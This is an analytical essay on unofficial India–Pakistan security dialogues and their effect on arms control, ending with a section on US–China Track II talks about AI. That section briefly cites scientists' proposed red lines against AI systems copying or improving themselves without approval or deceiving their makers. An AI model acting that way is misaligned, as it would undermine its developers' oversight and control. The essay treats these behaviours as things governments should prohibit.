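No public account seems to describe an unofficial group playing any part in those four days. Some members may have telephoned each other privately. But members of earlier groups have usually been willing to claim such a role afterwards, as the Balusa Group did over Kargil, so the lack of a claim is some evidence that no group played one. Four days was also too short to arrange the host, hotel and visas that a dialogue needs. The two weeks between the Pahalgam attack and the Indian strikes allowed a little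 more time, but no meeting from that period has become public either.

Aamer writes that the region has no functioning crisis-management system or sustained dialogue mechanisms. The Chao Track had met about six months before the fighting, so Aamer presumably meant official mechanisms.

The danger continued after the ceasefire of 10 May, which the International Crisis Group judged fragile that September. According to EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, troops of the two countries continued to exchange small-arms fire, and both governments tested missiles and accused each other of mismanaging their nuclear weapons. Any participants in unofficial meetings who could explain their side's intentions therefore had much to discuss.

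### From London to Colombo

About two weeks after the fighting, British specialists discussed it at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London. They suggested that informal talks between Indian and Pakistani officials in other countries might help restore stability, according to The Week's *Informal talks between Indian Pakistani officials in third-party countries* (2025). The institute then arranged such a meeting in July.

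Most public information about the meetings comes from two newspaper investigations that both relied on unnamed sources. In April 2026, Hindustan Times counted four meetings since the conflict, and The Week's *India Pakistan backchannel talks on despite freeze since Operation Sindoor* (2026) and The Financial Express repeated its findings. In June, ThePrint's *India-Pakistan held 3 rounds of Track II talks after Op Sindoor* (2026) confirmed three of these meetings and added one led by an Ottawa-based organisation. The press often called the meetings "back-channel" talks, but nobody has shown that either leader authorised the participants to bargain.

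| Date and place | Organiser | Who took part | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, London | IISS | Serving Pakistani military officials; no serving Indians | Not public; sources called the exchanges "intense" |
| October 2025, Muscat | IISS | Not public, though Hindustan Times classed it as Track 1.5 | Not public |
| 2025, place not public | An Ottawa-based organisation | Not public | Not public |
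| December 2025, Thailand | Chao Track | Academics, politicians, former officials and retired officers | Relations between the two militaries; preventing escalation |
| February 2026, Doha | A British think tank | Diplomats and former military officers | Various |
| June 2026, Colombo | IISS | Retired officials, politicians and one serving Pakistani diplomat | Terrorism, water, communication in a crisis, escalation |

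The entry for December 2025 combines two descriptions that are probably of the same meeting. Hindustan Times reported a Chao Track meeting in Thailand that month, and ThePrint described talks between former military officers in an unnamed capital east of India.

The newspapers say that India sent no serving officials to London. They do not say the same about Muscat, so one may have gone there. Officials told a parliamentary panel that there is currently no Track 1.5 dialogue, but that does not rule out a single meeting in October 2025.

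It is also unclear how many dialogues still exist. ThePrint's sources counted more than a dozen over the years. In the Stimson Center's *Visiting Fellow Research Roundtable*, a speaker introducing one of the Chao Track's organisers says there are three dialogues of its kind. Most of the dozen may have lapsed, or the speaker may have been counting only regular ones.

### Who attended in Colombo

The Colombo talks drew far more attention than the earlier ones, mostly because of a dispute over who was there. On 26 June 2026 Yousaf reported in The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, that foreign ministry officials from both countries had attended. The newspaper withheld all names, and Pakistan's foreign ministry declined to comment.

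The Indian broadcaster NDTV named six people. The Indians were General M.M. Naravane, a former army chief; Ram Madhav, a former general secretary of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP); and Ruchi Ghanashyam, a former diplomat. The Pakistanis were Sherry Rehman, a politician who had led the Pakistani side of the Chaophraya Dialogue; Isfandiyar Ali Khan Pataudi, a retired major general; and Sajjad Haider Khan, the foreign ministry's director general for South Asia and the only serving official of the six.

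According to NDTV's sources, the two groups held their own talks at a hotel for nearly two days during a larger IISS conference. They discussed terrorism, water, how to communicate when tension rises, and how to prevent another escalation, but made no breakthrough. Paul Kapur, the American assistant secretary of state for the region, attended a dinner for conference participants. Daily FT's *India, Pakistan hold backchannel talks in Colombo* (2026) cites an Indian broadcaster's report of similar talks in Bangkok that week. Little else is known about the Bangkok talks.

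India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, answered questions about the Colombo event on 29 June. Prokerala's *No official involvement, holds no value* (2026) reports that he said there had been "no official participation, no official support or involvement" on India's side, and that he could not speak for Pakistan. He said the retired officials who went to such events were distinguished but represented only themselves. "We really take no cognisance of these events," he added. Madhav went further and denied that there had been any Track II dialogue. He said the event was the institute's annual South Asia conference, with scholars from several countries, and that he had spoken at one session and left.

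The accounts conflict less than they appear to. A conference for several countries and a private meeting between two of them can take place in the same hotel, and Madhav could have attended only the conference, in which case NDTV's list is wrong about him. Misri is more likely than Yousaf to be right about whether a serving Indian official took part. He made a specific public denial, NDTV's list is consistent with it, and nobody has named the official Yousaf's sources meant. Those sources may also have wanted the meeting to sound important, just as Misri wanted it to sound trivial.

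Indian government sources told NDTV that the Colombo talks were not Track 1.5, because India had sent no serving official. But a senior Pakistani diplomat attended, so it is more accurate to call them Track 1.5 on the Pakistani side and Track II on the Indian side.

Several earlier dialogues had the same imbalance. A serving Pakistani general belonged to the Balusa Group, a Pakistani nuclear planner observed the CSIS workshops, and Pakistani foreign ministry officials joined a meeting in Islamabad in July 2019. The imbalance fits the governments' public positions, since Pakistan asks for talks and India refuses them. It also gives India an advantage, because the Indian participants can question a serving official while the Pakistanis have to guess how closely a retired general's views match those of the Indian government.

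Little is known about what the participants said to each other. Yousaf cites Sri Lankan media reports that they had looked for ways to pass their conclusions to official talks, though no official talks were taking place. Raksha Anirveda's *Track Dialogue* (2026) mentions Pakistani reports of a possible exchange in which India would restore the Indus Waters Treaty and Pakistan would reopen its airspace. The Indian government denied this.

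### Support and opposition at home

Some unexpected people in India have supported dialogue. In May 2026 Dattatreya Hosabale, general secretary of the RSS, the Hindu nationalist organisation from which the BJP grew, said India should answer attacks appropriately but "should not close doors". The RSS's head, Mohan Bhagwat, supported him. General Naravane defended Track II and said Indians should know that people across the border "are not sworn enemies".

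A Raksha Anirveda article suggested that these remarks were a test of public opinion. If so, the angry response would explain why nobody in Delhi would then admit to a role in the Colombo meeting, though the government may have known about it. The article opposed any dialogue, arguing that India would be talking to Pakistani politicians while Pakistan's army made the decisions. It also argued that the army needs India as an enemy and would take Indian participation as a sign that India was anxious for peace.

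Days after Colombo, more than a hundred prominent Indians and Pakistanis reportedly signed a letter asking their governments to restore dialogue. One signatory, the Kashmiri leader Mirwaiz Umar Farooq, said that civil society had to step in because the governments were hardly talking, according to Pakistan Telegraph's *Normalising ties with country*. Politicians from both main Indian parties criticised the letter. Gaurav Vallabh of the BJP said that peace could not be one-sided. Manish Tewari, of the opposition Congress party, called the appeal "misty-eyed romanticism" and said that a terrorist attack had followed every Indian attempt to reach out.

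Tewari could point to the Kargil war, which came three months after the Lahore summit, and the Pathankot attack, which followed a meeting of the prime ministers in Lahore. But the Pahalgam attack came after more than nine years without a structured official dialogue, so refusing to talk has not prevented attacks either.

Unofficial talks are less controversial in Pakistan because the government wants official ones, but people there doubt whether they lead anywhere. A retired diplomat who had attended earlier rounds told Yousaf that some of the Indian participants seemed to favour dialogue, but that people generally thought Modi's government was not ready to move. In November 2026 the Pakistani scholar Moonis Ahmar called for official, unofficial and citizens' talks all to resume, in The Friday Times' *Reviving The Indo-Pakistan Peace Process* (2026). Ahmar blamed the Modi government for much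 of the decline and asked why Indian civil society had been so quiet. The article appeared only five months after Colombo, which suggests that the meetings had made little impression even on a specialist who approves of them.

ThePrint's sources had expected at least two more meetings in 2026. Apart from the June meetings, none appears to have become public by the end of November. Opposition politicians criticised even the Pakistani minister's visit to Delhi that month, which the Indian government described as multilateral cultural engagement (Sam, 2026, *Pakistani Minister Musadik Malik Arrives In Delhi For SCO Forum*).

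### What New Delhi could learn

An unnamed person told Hindustan Times that the meetings since the conflict had kept a channel open and helped each side to "gauge the temperature" of the other. ThePrint's sources said the participants now spend most of their time discussing how to prevent escalation, and less on Kashmir or the Indus Waters Treaty. They also said Pakistan's army had taken more formal control over which Pakistanis attend and what messages they bring. One participant described the meetings as a "sounding board" and a "courier" for telling New Delhi what the army is thinking. Some of the Indian delegations brief senior national security officials when they return.

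If this is accurate, Misri's remark about taking "no cognisance" was only formally true. It also partly answers the objection that the DGMO hotline makes such meetings unnecessary, because a hotline is poorly suited to spending two days asking people chosen by the Pakistani army what that army would do after another attack like Pahalgam, and why.

Because the army selects and instructs the Pakistani participants, they can tell Indians something about the institution that makes the decisions. They avoid the problem Shah complained of in 1997, that retired officials spoke for institutions that no longer listened to them. But they are unlikely to question the army's position and will say what the army wants India to believe, so Indian officials have to treat these briefings like any other message from an adversary. A delegation under this control would also find it much harder to depart from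 official policy, as the Ottawa members did in 2011 when they endorsed a ban on deploying battlefield nuclear weapons.

Public evidence shows that Indians and Pakistanis met about two months after a serious conflict and kept meeting for most of a year. Serving Pakistani officials sometimes attended. That is more than Neemrana managed after 2015. The claim that Indian officials received useful briefings comes from anonymous participants, who are likely to think well of their own work. Nobody has identified a misunderstanding that the meetings corrected, or a decision that either government made differently because of them. The talks reportedly became calmer after London, but the two armies were still exchanging fire.

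ThePrint's participant also said the Indian government knew about the meetings but was not involved. India can therefore learn about the Pakistani army's thinking without giving up its public position, which makes that position a little easier to maintain. Pakistan seems to have feared something like this when it held up a Neemrana round before 2018. This is the best recent evidence that unofficial talks displace official ones, but it supports only a weak version of that explanation. India's demand that terrorism end first is enough to explain why it refuses official talks, and it would probably keep refusing them if the unofficial meetings stopped. Pakistan now sends serving officials instead of blocking meetings, so it apparently considers the contact worthwhile on these terms.

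## What the cases show when set side by side

Eleven unofficial dialogues and workshop series have left enough of a public record to compare. None produced a weapons limit that both governments accepted, and researchers can trace only a few smaller ideas even part of the way into official policy.

| Case | Convener | Members' closeness to power | Kind of proposal | Official talks at the time | Result |
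|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neemrana, 1991–2018 | American information service, then foundations | Former foreign secretaries who reported to both ministries | Options for Kashmir; permits for a cross-border bus | Running, stopped and restarted several times | Official permits of 2005 resembled the group's idea |
| Stimson and Sandia workshops, from about 1990 | American institutions | Retired officers, scholars and a few serving officials | Warnings, monitoring, undeployed missiles | Mixed | Governments adopted warnings, through official talks, but no limits |
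| Balusa Group, 1995–2003 | A former American official | A serving Pakistani general; several future ministers | Gas pipeline from Iran | Mostly stopped | Officials negotiated over it; India left in 2008 |
| Kashmir Study Group, from 1996 | A Kashmir-born American businessman | Prominent Americans with access to leaders | Sovereign entity in Kashmir | Mostly stopped | Partial likeness to the later official draft |
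| Naval talks, from 2001 | Canadian and Malaysian institutions | Former navy chiefs | Release of fishermen; rules for incidents at sea | Leaders preparing a summit, then a long break | Fishermen freed; officials discussed the draft rules but signed nothing |
| Pugwash, 2002–08 | International scientists' organisation | Politicians, Kashmiris and a future national security adviser | Travel, trade and self-government in Kashmir | Stopped, then running | Kashmiris from both sides met; no traced effect on the official draft |
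| CSIS project, 2003–04 | American research institute | A future national security adviser; a serving Pakistani observer | Nuclear risk reduction centres | Restarting | Governments did not open the centres |
| Ottawa nuclear group, 2009–13 | Canadian university | Former foreign secretaries and a former nuclear commander | Limits on short-range missiles; warnings | Stopped, then running, then stopped | No measure traced into an agreement |
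| Siachen group, 2012 | Canadian university and American institute | Former army and air force chiefs | Phased, monitored withdrawal | Running until the following January | Both armies stayed |
| Chaophraya Dialogue, from about 2009 | Pakistani and Indian institutes, with an Australian one for a time | Retired officials, members of parliament, editors | Visas, exchanges, crisis communication | Stopped during most early rounds and again now | Contact continued; some visa rules eased |
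| IISS meetings, 2025–26 | British research institute | Serving Pakistanis, mostly retired Indians | Avoiding escalation | Closed | Indians reportedly briefed their government |

Members' access to power explains little of the difference in results. The CSIS group included a future national security adviser, and Balusa included a serving general. Yet the governments never opened the CSIS group's centres, and India abandoned Balusa's pipeline. The naval group consisted mostly of retired officers and once could not afford to meet for three years, but it has the best claim to a concrete result, the release of almost 600 fishermen.

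The subject of a proposal seems to matter more. Proposals on fishermen, bus permits and business visas didn't require either army to give anything up. The governments acted on them in 2001, 2005 and 2011, when the leaders were preparing for a summit or officials were already talking.

This comparison favours groups that published something. It would miss a dialogue that quietly changed a minister's mind, or one that ended after two meetings.

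### Formal talks and the growth of dialogues

Official meetings did not become rarer as unofficial ones multiplied, which is evidence against the idea that unofficial dialogue displaced formal talks. The foreign secretaries held seven rounds of talks between 1990 and January 1994, while American officials were setting up the early dialogues. Official contacts resumed in the first half of 1997, according to a Stimson Center study. By that August, according to Shah, more than forty unofficial initiatives were operating across South Asia. From 2004, the Composite Dialogue, the Kashmir back channel and the Pugwash meetings all ran at once.

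Official talks broke down over Kashmir in 1994 and over the Mumbai attack in 2008, and unofficial activity grew after each breakdown. But Peter Jones began planning the Ottawa Dialogue in 2007, when official relations were unusually good. Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of unofficial meetings, so these comparisons rest on a few well-documented groups rather than a correlation.

Participants also kept asking for official talks. Those at the Pugwash workshop of May 2003 did so, and Ahmed records that they also asked for an end to hostile rhetoric. The Jinnah Institute's *Delhi Dialogue III* (2014) reports that in March 2014 a group of journalists, former officers and diplomats in New Delhi urged the governments to resume official talks, which had been on hold for more than a year. Havewala, writing for the Stimson Center before the foreign ministers met in Islamabad in July 2010,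 recommended combining official dialogue with Track II.

These appeals show that the participants did not want to replace diplomats. A government could still have used their meetings that way, so what officials said and did is better evidence. No official of either country is on public record as declining formal talks because unofficial ones were under way. India's government had at least two good opportunities to give this excuse, when members of parliament asked about Track II in December 2010 and August 2026. Official dialogue had stopped both times, but the minister did not present the unofficial meetings as a substitute on either occasion.

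Many officials seem to have disliked the meetings. *Beyond Boundaries*, a 1997 report by Navnita Chadha Behera, Paul Evans and Gowher Rizvi, drew on interviews with about 250 people who had taken part in South Asian dialogues (reviewed in Wadlow 2003). One official complained of "well-intentioned people wasting their time and ours". Many officials saw no use for the dialogues even for testing reactions to proposals, particularly on Kashmir, confidence-building and nuclear weapons.

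Shah thought the two bureaucracies were protecting their monopoly over relations with the other country. If so, they feared that unofficial dialogue would displace them, which is almost the opposite of using it to avoid work. Kaye describes a similar fear in the Middle East. Israeli officials suspected an Egyptian-sponsored nuclear dialogue of trying to turn Israeli academics against their government, and reportedly asked Washington to stop funding it.

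Officials could have made the excuse privately to the Americans. The Balusa Group's convener debriefed the United States government after meetings, according to FPRI's *Track II Indo-Pakistani Diplomacy 1995-2003 BALUSA Group* (2017). Washington therefore knew that influential Indians and Pakistanis were talking, and might have pressed their governments less. But while Balusa was still active, Washington imposed sanctions on both countries after the 1998 tests and demanded progress in official talks, so any easing of pressure didn't last.

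### Money, people and pressure for results

A subtler criticism, which does not assume that any minister acted in bad faith, is that unofficial dialogues absorbed resources that could have gone into changing policy. Foundations paid for conferences, former officials saved their arguments for private meetings, and agreed statements gave sponsors something to show for their money. On this view, the participants could have made the lack of official talks easier to tolerate even if they all sincerely wanted those talks.

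The argument that unofficial dialogue took money from official diplomacy is weak. Ford, W. Alton Jones, Rockefeller and organisations from Germany, Japan, Canada and Australia paid for much of the dialogue, and they would not otherwise have funded the two foreign ministries. Official talks also did not stop for lack of money.

The dialogues competed with other unofficial work for money. *Beyond Boundaries*, as quoted by Shah, found general agreement that there were "more good projects than available funding". Some of the money spent on repeated meetings might otherwise have gone to the independent research institutions that Perkovich found lacking. But RAND counts the growth of regional policy centres among the South Asian dialogues' achievements, so sponsors did not have to choose entirely between meetings and institutions.

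The argument about people is harder to dismiss. By 1997 taking part had become prestigious, and members disliked giving up their places. A former foreign secretary who wanted to be invited back, and to be heard at the old ministry, had good reason not to attack it in public. Shah found that until recently the organisers had also almost completely excluded journalists from the newspapers most people read, those in Urdu, Hindi and other regional languages. Pakistan's two leading Urdu dailies sold five times as many copies as five of its main English papers combined.

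But these former officials probably would not have campaigned for arms control otherwise. Most of them broadly supported official policy, and public dissent was risky. In February 1996 the Islamabad chapter of the Pakistan–India People's Forum held a seminar on India's Prithvi missile. Several Urdu papers accused the speakers of slandering the armed forces and Islam, and ran headlines calling for their execution. A retired general could reasonably have preferred a private meeting even if no foundation had funded it.

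Agreed statements may have reduced the pressure for results from the dialogues' sponsors, because a sponsor can put a list of twenty measures in an annual report whether or not a government reads the list. They don't seem to have reduced the pressure on governments, since Washington pressed both capitals in 1990, before most of the dialogues existed, and again in 1998, when there were dozens. Shah also noticed that the lack of results helped opponents of the dialogues, who cited it as proof that the exercise was a futile foreign scheme.

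The general claim of displacement therefore has little support. It is plausible, more narrowly, that dialogues kept some well-informed people talking to each other who might otherwise have talked to voters. Nobody has shown how many such people there were, or that voters would have listened.

### What participants thought the meetings achieved

Kaye cites a 1994 survey by the Centre for Policy Research in New Delhi. Every respondent called the dialogues useful or very useful, but only 17.5 percent thought they were effective in influencing policy.

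It is unclear whom the Centre surveyed. If it counted everyone equally, the smallest sample that could produce 17.5 percent is 40 people, of whom seven said yes. The Centre may have surveyed participants in its own South Asia Dialogues. *Perspectives on South Asia* (Pai Panandiker and Behera, 2000) describes that series as bringing together leading members of civil society from India, Pakistan, Nepal, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh between 1991 and 1997. The collection covers democratisation, women and culture, and human rights as well as conflict. If these were the respondents, we can learn little from the survey about discussions of missiles among retired generals.

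The unanimous praise is weak evidence, since people who think meetings are useless tend not to attend them. The lower figure is more credible because participants had an interest in believing that they influenced policy. It may still be wrong, because most participants could not see what happened to their ideas inside a ministry, and the breakdown of official India–Pakistan talks in January of that year may have made them pessimistic.

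*Beyond Boundaries* found the same mixture of approval and doubt among its much larger group. According to Wadlow, most of those involved considered the dialogues useful but disagreed about why. Some thought unofficial work could have only a marginal effect until governments decided to improve relations. Others thought governments were too fragile to act until private citizens had built public support, though the people available to build it were mostly English-speaking men over fifty.

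These publications provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Behera co-wrote *Beyond Boundaries*, co-edited the Centre's collection and wrote the chapter from which Kaye takes several of her South Asian examples. Rizvi worked for the Ford Foundation, which helped pay for *Beyond Boundaries*, Shah's study and Neemrana itself. Ford's money did not stop these writers from publishing severe criticism, but when they agree, they may be drawing on much the same interviews and acquaintances.

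### Contact in long freezes and short crises

There is little evidence that the dialogues carried useful messages in emergencies. The Balusa Group claims to have done so during the Kargil war, but the claim remains unsupported, and no group has publicly claimed a similar role during the May 2025 conflict.

Claims about the Middle East can be more specific. Kaye learned of an Israeli associated with the Likud party who, before Benjamin Netanyahu became prime minister, used contacts from an unofficial dialogue to arrange meetings between him and Jordanian officials, including Crown Prince Hassan. Historians can check a story like that against diaries and other people's memories. A comparable account of Kargil would greatly strengthen the case for Balusa.

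Unofficial dialogue did better at maintaining contact during long periods without official talks. Neemrana met during the gap between 1994 and 1997, Chaophraya after the Mumbai attacks, and several groups after May 2025. Neemrana did not meet for about three years after 2015, but some other group was usually meeting. These meetings gave participants time to explain how their armies thought.

But people who know both countries well can still misjudge what the governments will do next, and officials who rely on them will sometimes be wrong too. In August 1997, after the prime ministers had met in the Maldives and begun using a hotline, Shah wrote that the atmosphere around official talks had never been better. The talks stalled the next month.

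The contact explanation is therefore plausible for long freezes and mostly unproven for short crises. Contact also changed attitudes. RAND says some participants became more cooperative, while others came to think worse of the other side. Those who came to think worse of it may still have understood it correctly, since an accurate understanding of Pakistan's doctrine could leave an Indian general more worried.

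### Kaye's comparison with the Middle East

Kaye concluded in 2007 that South Asian dialogues had been somewhat more effective than those in the Middle East, and gave several reasons. India and Pakistan had diplomatic relations, while many Arab governments still refused to recognise Israel. Indians and Pakistanis had more culture in common than Arabs and Israelis did, and more regional institutes in South Asia had taken up the dialogues' ideas. Kaye also judged that South Asian publics were more ready for reconciliation than their governments, whereas Arab governments were more willing than their publics to accept Israel.

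The Middle Eastern dialogues were substantial. RAND estimates that about 750 people, some 200 of them from the military, attended roughly 100 events there in the 1990s. A Jordanian participant who wrote a study with an Israeli told Kaye that it had influenced the security section of the two countries' peace treaty. This is a participant's account of their own work, but if it is true, the region with the less effective dialogues got an unofficial idea into a peace treaty, which India and Pakistan have not done.

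Kaye's ranking also leaves out the most famous success, the secret talks near Oslo in the early 1990s, which began unofficially and led to an agreement between Israel and the Palestinians. Kaye classes these talks as "hard" Track II and most regional dialogues as "soft". The distinction is fair, but without it South Asia would probably not rank first.

The timing of the comparison also made South Asia look better. In early 2007 India and Pakistan signed their agreement on nuclear accidents and were close to a settlement on Kashmir, while official Arab–Israeli talks were deadlocked. Kaye names that deadlock as one reason for the poorer results in the Middle East. If she had compared the two regions in 2009, after the Mumbai attack, she might have found a smaller difference.

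The Middle Eastern record also bears on displacement. When official talks between Israel and the Palestinians stopped making progress, Arab–Israeli dialogues found it harder to meet in the region and to raise money. Organisers turned to Iran and Gulf security instead. Official and unofficial contact declined together, the opposite of what we would expect if one were replacing the other. This also counts against the contact explanation, since the dialogues struggled when officials were achieving least. Chaophraya's early rounds show that South Asian groups could sometimes avoid these difficulties.

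Kaye concluded that unofficial security dialogues rarely change policy dramatically and mainly affect what influential people know and believe. She criticised writers on conflict resolution for overstating the results and scholars of international relations for mostly ignoring the subject. She still recommended investing in the dialogues because she thought any effect on policy would probably take a long time. Nearly twenty years later, that argument is weaker for arms control between India and Pakistan.

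### Testing the political obstacles

There is some independent evidence of what Pakistan's leaders wanted in the mid-1990s. Benazir Bhutto's first government agreed to the 1988 pledge on nuclear sites. When she returned to office in 1993, the scholar Samina Ahmed argued, she depended on the army's goodwill and kept her policies within its interests, especially towards India (cited in a 1998 Stimson Center study). The official talks collapsed a few months after her return, even though Neemrana, which had not existed in 1988, was meeting regularly by then. The army was probably not the only reason, because the Kashmir insurgency had begun since 1988 and would have made any Pakistani leader more cautious.

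Kaye reports that unofficial talks between India and Bangladesh helped to resolve their dispute over the Farakka Barrage, a dam on the Ganges, and led to a treaty on sharing the river's water. Two participants later took high office, which made them the sort of "mentors" that Kaye thinks a dialogue needs. I.K. Gujral became India's foreign minister and then prime minister, and S.A.M.S. Kibria, who had attended the first two rounds for Bangladesh, became its finance minister.

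Gujral was also prime minister in June 1997, when Indian and Pakistani officials agreed on eight subjects for talks, which stalled that September. He clearly valued unofficial dialogue and helped to get a treaty with Bangladesh but not with Pakistan, so a friendly leader in Delhi was evidently not enough. The comparison is imperfect, because India and Bangladesh could divide a river by volume and season, and Bangladesh neither posed a nuclear threat to India nor claimed Kashmir. Gujral also had little time. But under the political-obstacle explanation, those differences in what the governments wanted and feared are the ones that should matter.

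Lack of access or expertise cannot explain the whole record. Kaye reported that the Delhi Policy Group, which worked on nuclear reductions and on the smallest arsenal that would deter an attack, regularly briefed both foreign ministries. She also cited Rajesh Basrur's argument that outsiders could influence India's nuclear thinking because few officials understood how the weapons would operate. In 2005 Kaye thought that these outsiders, who mostly favoured restraint, might significantly influence policy over time. Despite their access and knowledge, the two countries have not yet agreed on a limit.

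The hardest results to explain this way are still the undemanding measures that the governments did not adopt, such as notice of cruise missile tests. Perhaps military planners objected for reasons they kept secret, or perhaps nobody senior gave the idea much attention. Neglect is a political obstacle only in a loose sense, since a persistent official might have overcome it.

Political obstacles still explain the absence of arms control itself better than the other two explanations do. If RAND was right that South Asian publics were more conciliatory than their governments, the obstacles in 2007 came mainly from armies, ministries and leaders. Since the Pahalgam attack, politicians from both of India's main parties have opposed dialogue while terrorism continues, so public opinion may now be a larger obstacle than it was then.

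### The missing counterfactual

To measure what unofficial dialogue achieved, we would need to know what India and Pakistan would have done without it. They have had such dialogues throughout their history as openly nuclear powers, so there is no comparable period without them. They signed the 1988 pledge before the main dialogues began, so they could reach a nuclear agreement without Neemrana or its successors. They have signed no nuclear agreements since 2007, even with several groups active. Between those dates, the dialogues could have made agreements more likely, sped them up by a year or two, or made no difference.

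There are too few agreements for statistics to help much. Organisers also tend to start dialogues when relations are bad, so a simple comparison could make the dialogues look harmful even if they helped. And if unofficial arguments persuaded someone in Delhi or Rawalpindi, where Pakistan's army has its headquarters, to build fewer missiles, that restraint would not appear in any treaty. Himal's *Nothing official about it* argues that these initiatives should be judged against the background of the region's deep conflicts of history, geopolitics and economics. That is reasonable, but almost any failure could be excused by pointing to those conflicts.

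Research on transfer has not solved the problem. In *Post-1998 Track II Diplomacy Between India and the USA*, Bhabani Mishra judged unofficial dialogues between those two countries against criteria developed for the study, which is better than asking whether people found them useful. But the evidence came from interviews with Indian experts, so it gives only an Indian view. No later study appears to have taken a full list of India–Pakistan proposals and recorded what happened to each one in both governments.

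Accidental gaps in funding might come closest to an experiment, and the naval group's three years without money are one example. The group's claim to influence would look much stronger if arrests of fishermen rose during that gap, fell when the group resumed, and did not follow the general state of relations. Such a study would have to separate the effects of the lack of meetings from those of the Mumbai attack, which happened in the middle of the gap. Studying a few such interruptions across several groups would be more informative than another round of interviews with participants.

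Government files would help to separate the explanations:

- **Displacement** would gain support if American records of talks with Indian or Pakistani officials showed them offering Neemrana as a reason to postpone formal negotiations. The mid-1990s would be the best period to search.
- **Contact** would gain support from a briefing note in which a participant corrected a specific mistake about the other side, especially if officials then changed a decision and had no other source for the information.
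- **Political obstacles** would gain support if army or ministry files showed officials studying a finished proposal, such as the Ottawa limits on short-range missiles, and rejecting it because of a military interest.

The files might also show that nobody in authority read the proposal. Shah could not rule this out for Neemrana's ideas, and it remains possible for most of the later texts. If officials never examined the proposal, they did not exactly refuse it, and better ways of getting ideas to them might have helped. If they examined it carefully and decided they wanted the missiles, another workshop would probably not have changed their minds.

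## What the record suggests for unofficial dialogues on AI

American and Chinese specialists have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since about 2019. In September 2026 their governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, but they have not agreed to limit AI. India and Pakistan also agreed to warn each other but refused to limit their arms. Unlike India and Pakistan, the United States and China still hold official talks, so people in the unofficial dialogues can pass their ideas on to the officials involved.

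### The main unofficial dialogues

The best known unofficial dialogue on AI is probably the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together senior scientists from China and the West. By early 2026 IDAIS listed four meetings: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Participants in Shanghai included Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, and Andrew Yao, a leading Chinese computer scientist. Both have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in their field.

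The scientists have published a statement from every meeting. In Oxford they called for global action on AI safety. In Beijing they recommended "red lines", things no developer should allow an AI system to do, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, deceiving its makers, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The Shanghai statement dealt with misalignment, the risk that an AI system will pursue goals its makers did not intend.

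The Venice statement, published in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, describes how governments might enforce the red lines. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that their systems would not cross those lines. An international body would coordinate this work and could eventually set standards and commit to verification methods. Governments could penalise countries that broke the rules, for example by restricting their access to markets. Experts and safety authorities would also set up incident reporting and contingency plans.

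A ban on a type of AI system, with outside checks and penalties, would be the AI equivalent of arms control. The scientists agreed on red lines at their second meeting, while the Ottawa nuclear group took more than two years to agree on its missile limits. But professors, like retired officers, do not have to defend such agreements as government officials.

Other dialogues are closer to the South Asian model of former officials talking about security. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, who both worked in the Obama White House, drew on seven years of a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. They said the United States and China both worry that AI will help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Scott Singer, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's work on Chinese AI, also convenes Track II dialogues, according to the author note to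 Singer and Munga (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Private Americans can also reach senior Chinese officials. In October 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, discussed AI governance with John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees, and the newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang called for globally applicable rules and standards, and that the Americans said they hoped for more cooperation on AI. Nothing in the report suggests that either side changed its mind.

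### Where official contact stands

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, to discuss AI, but announced no second round. When President Trump visited Beijing two years later, the governments agreed to resume talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The agreement was probably still vague. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that neither government's account of the summit explicitly mentioned competition over technology.

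That September, the United States and China proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said that officials from the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Two days later, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced an incident channel and another round of the dialogue in the autumn.

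The American and Chinese announcements matched almost word for word, except that the Trump administration calls the technology "super intelligence". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

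On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the governments, through the dialogue, to share methods of testing advanced models and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). They made no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

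Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the November round took place or that the incident channel is working. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

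### Did the unofficial talks contribute?

The incident channel is the idea most likely to have passed from an unofficial dialogue to governments, because the scientists at Venice had asked for incident reporting two years earlier. But the resemblance is loose, since the scientists wanted experts and safety authorities to report incidents as part of an international system, while the governments agreed on a line between two capitals. The general idea was also old. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, and in 2004 the CSIS group recommended that India and Pakistan set up centres for exchanging warnings. No American or Chinese negotiator appears to have publicly credited an unofficial group with the channel.

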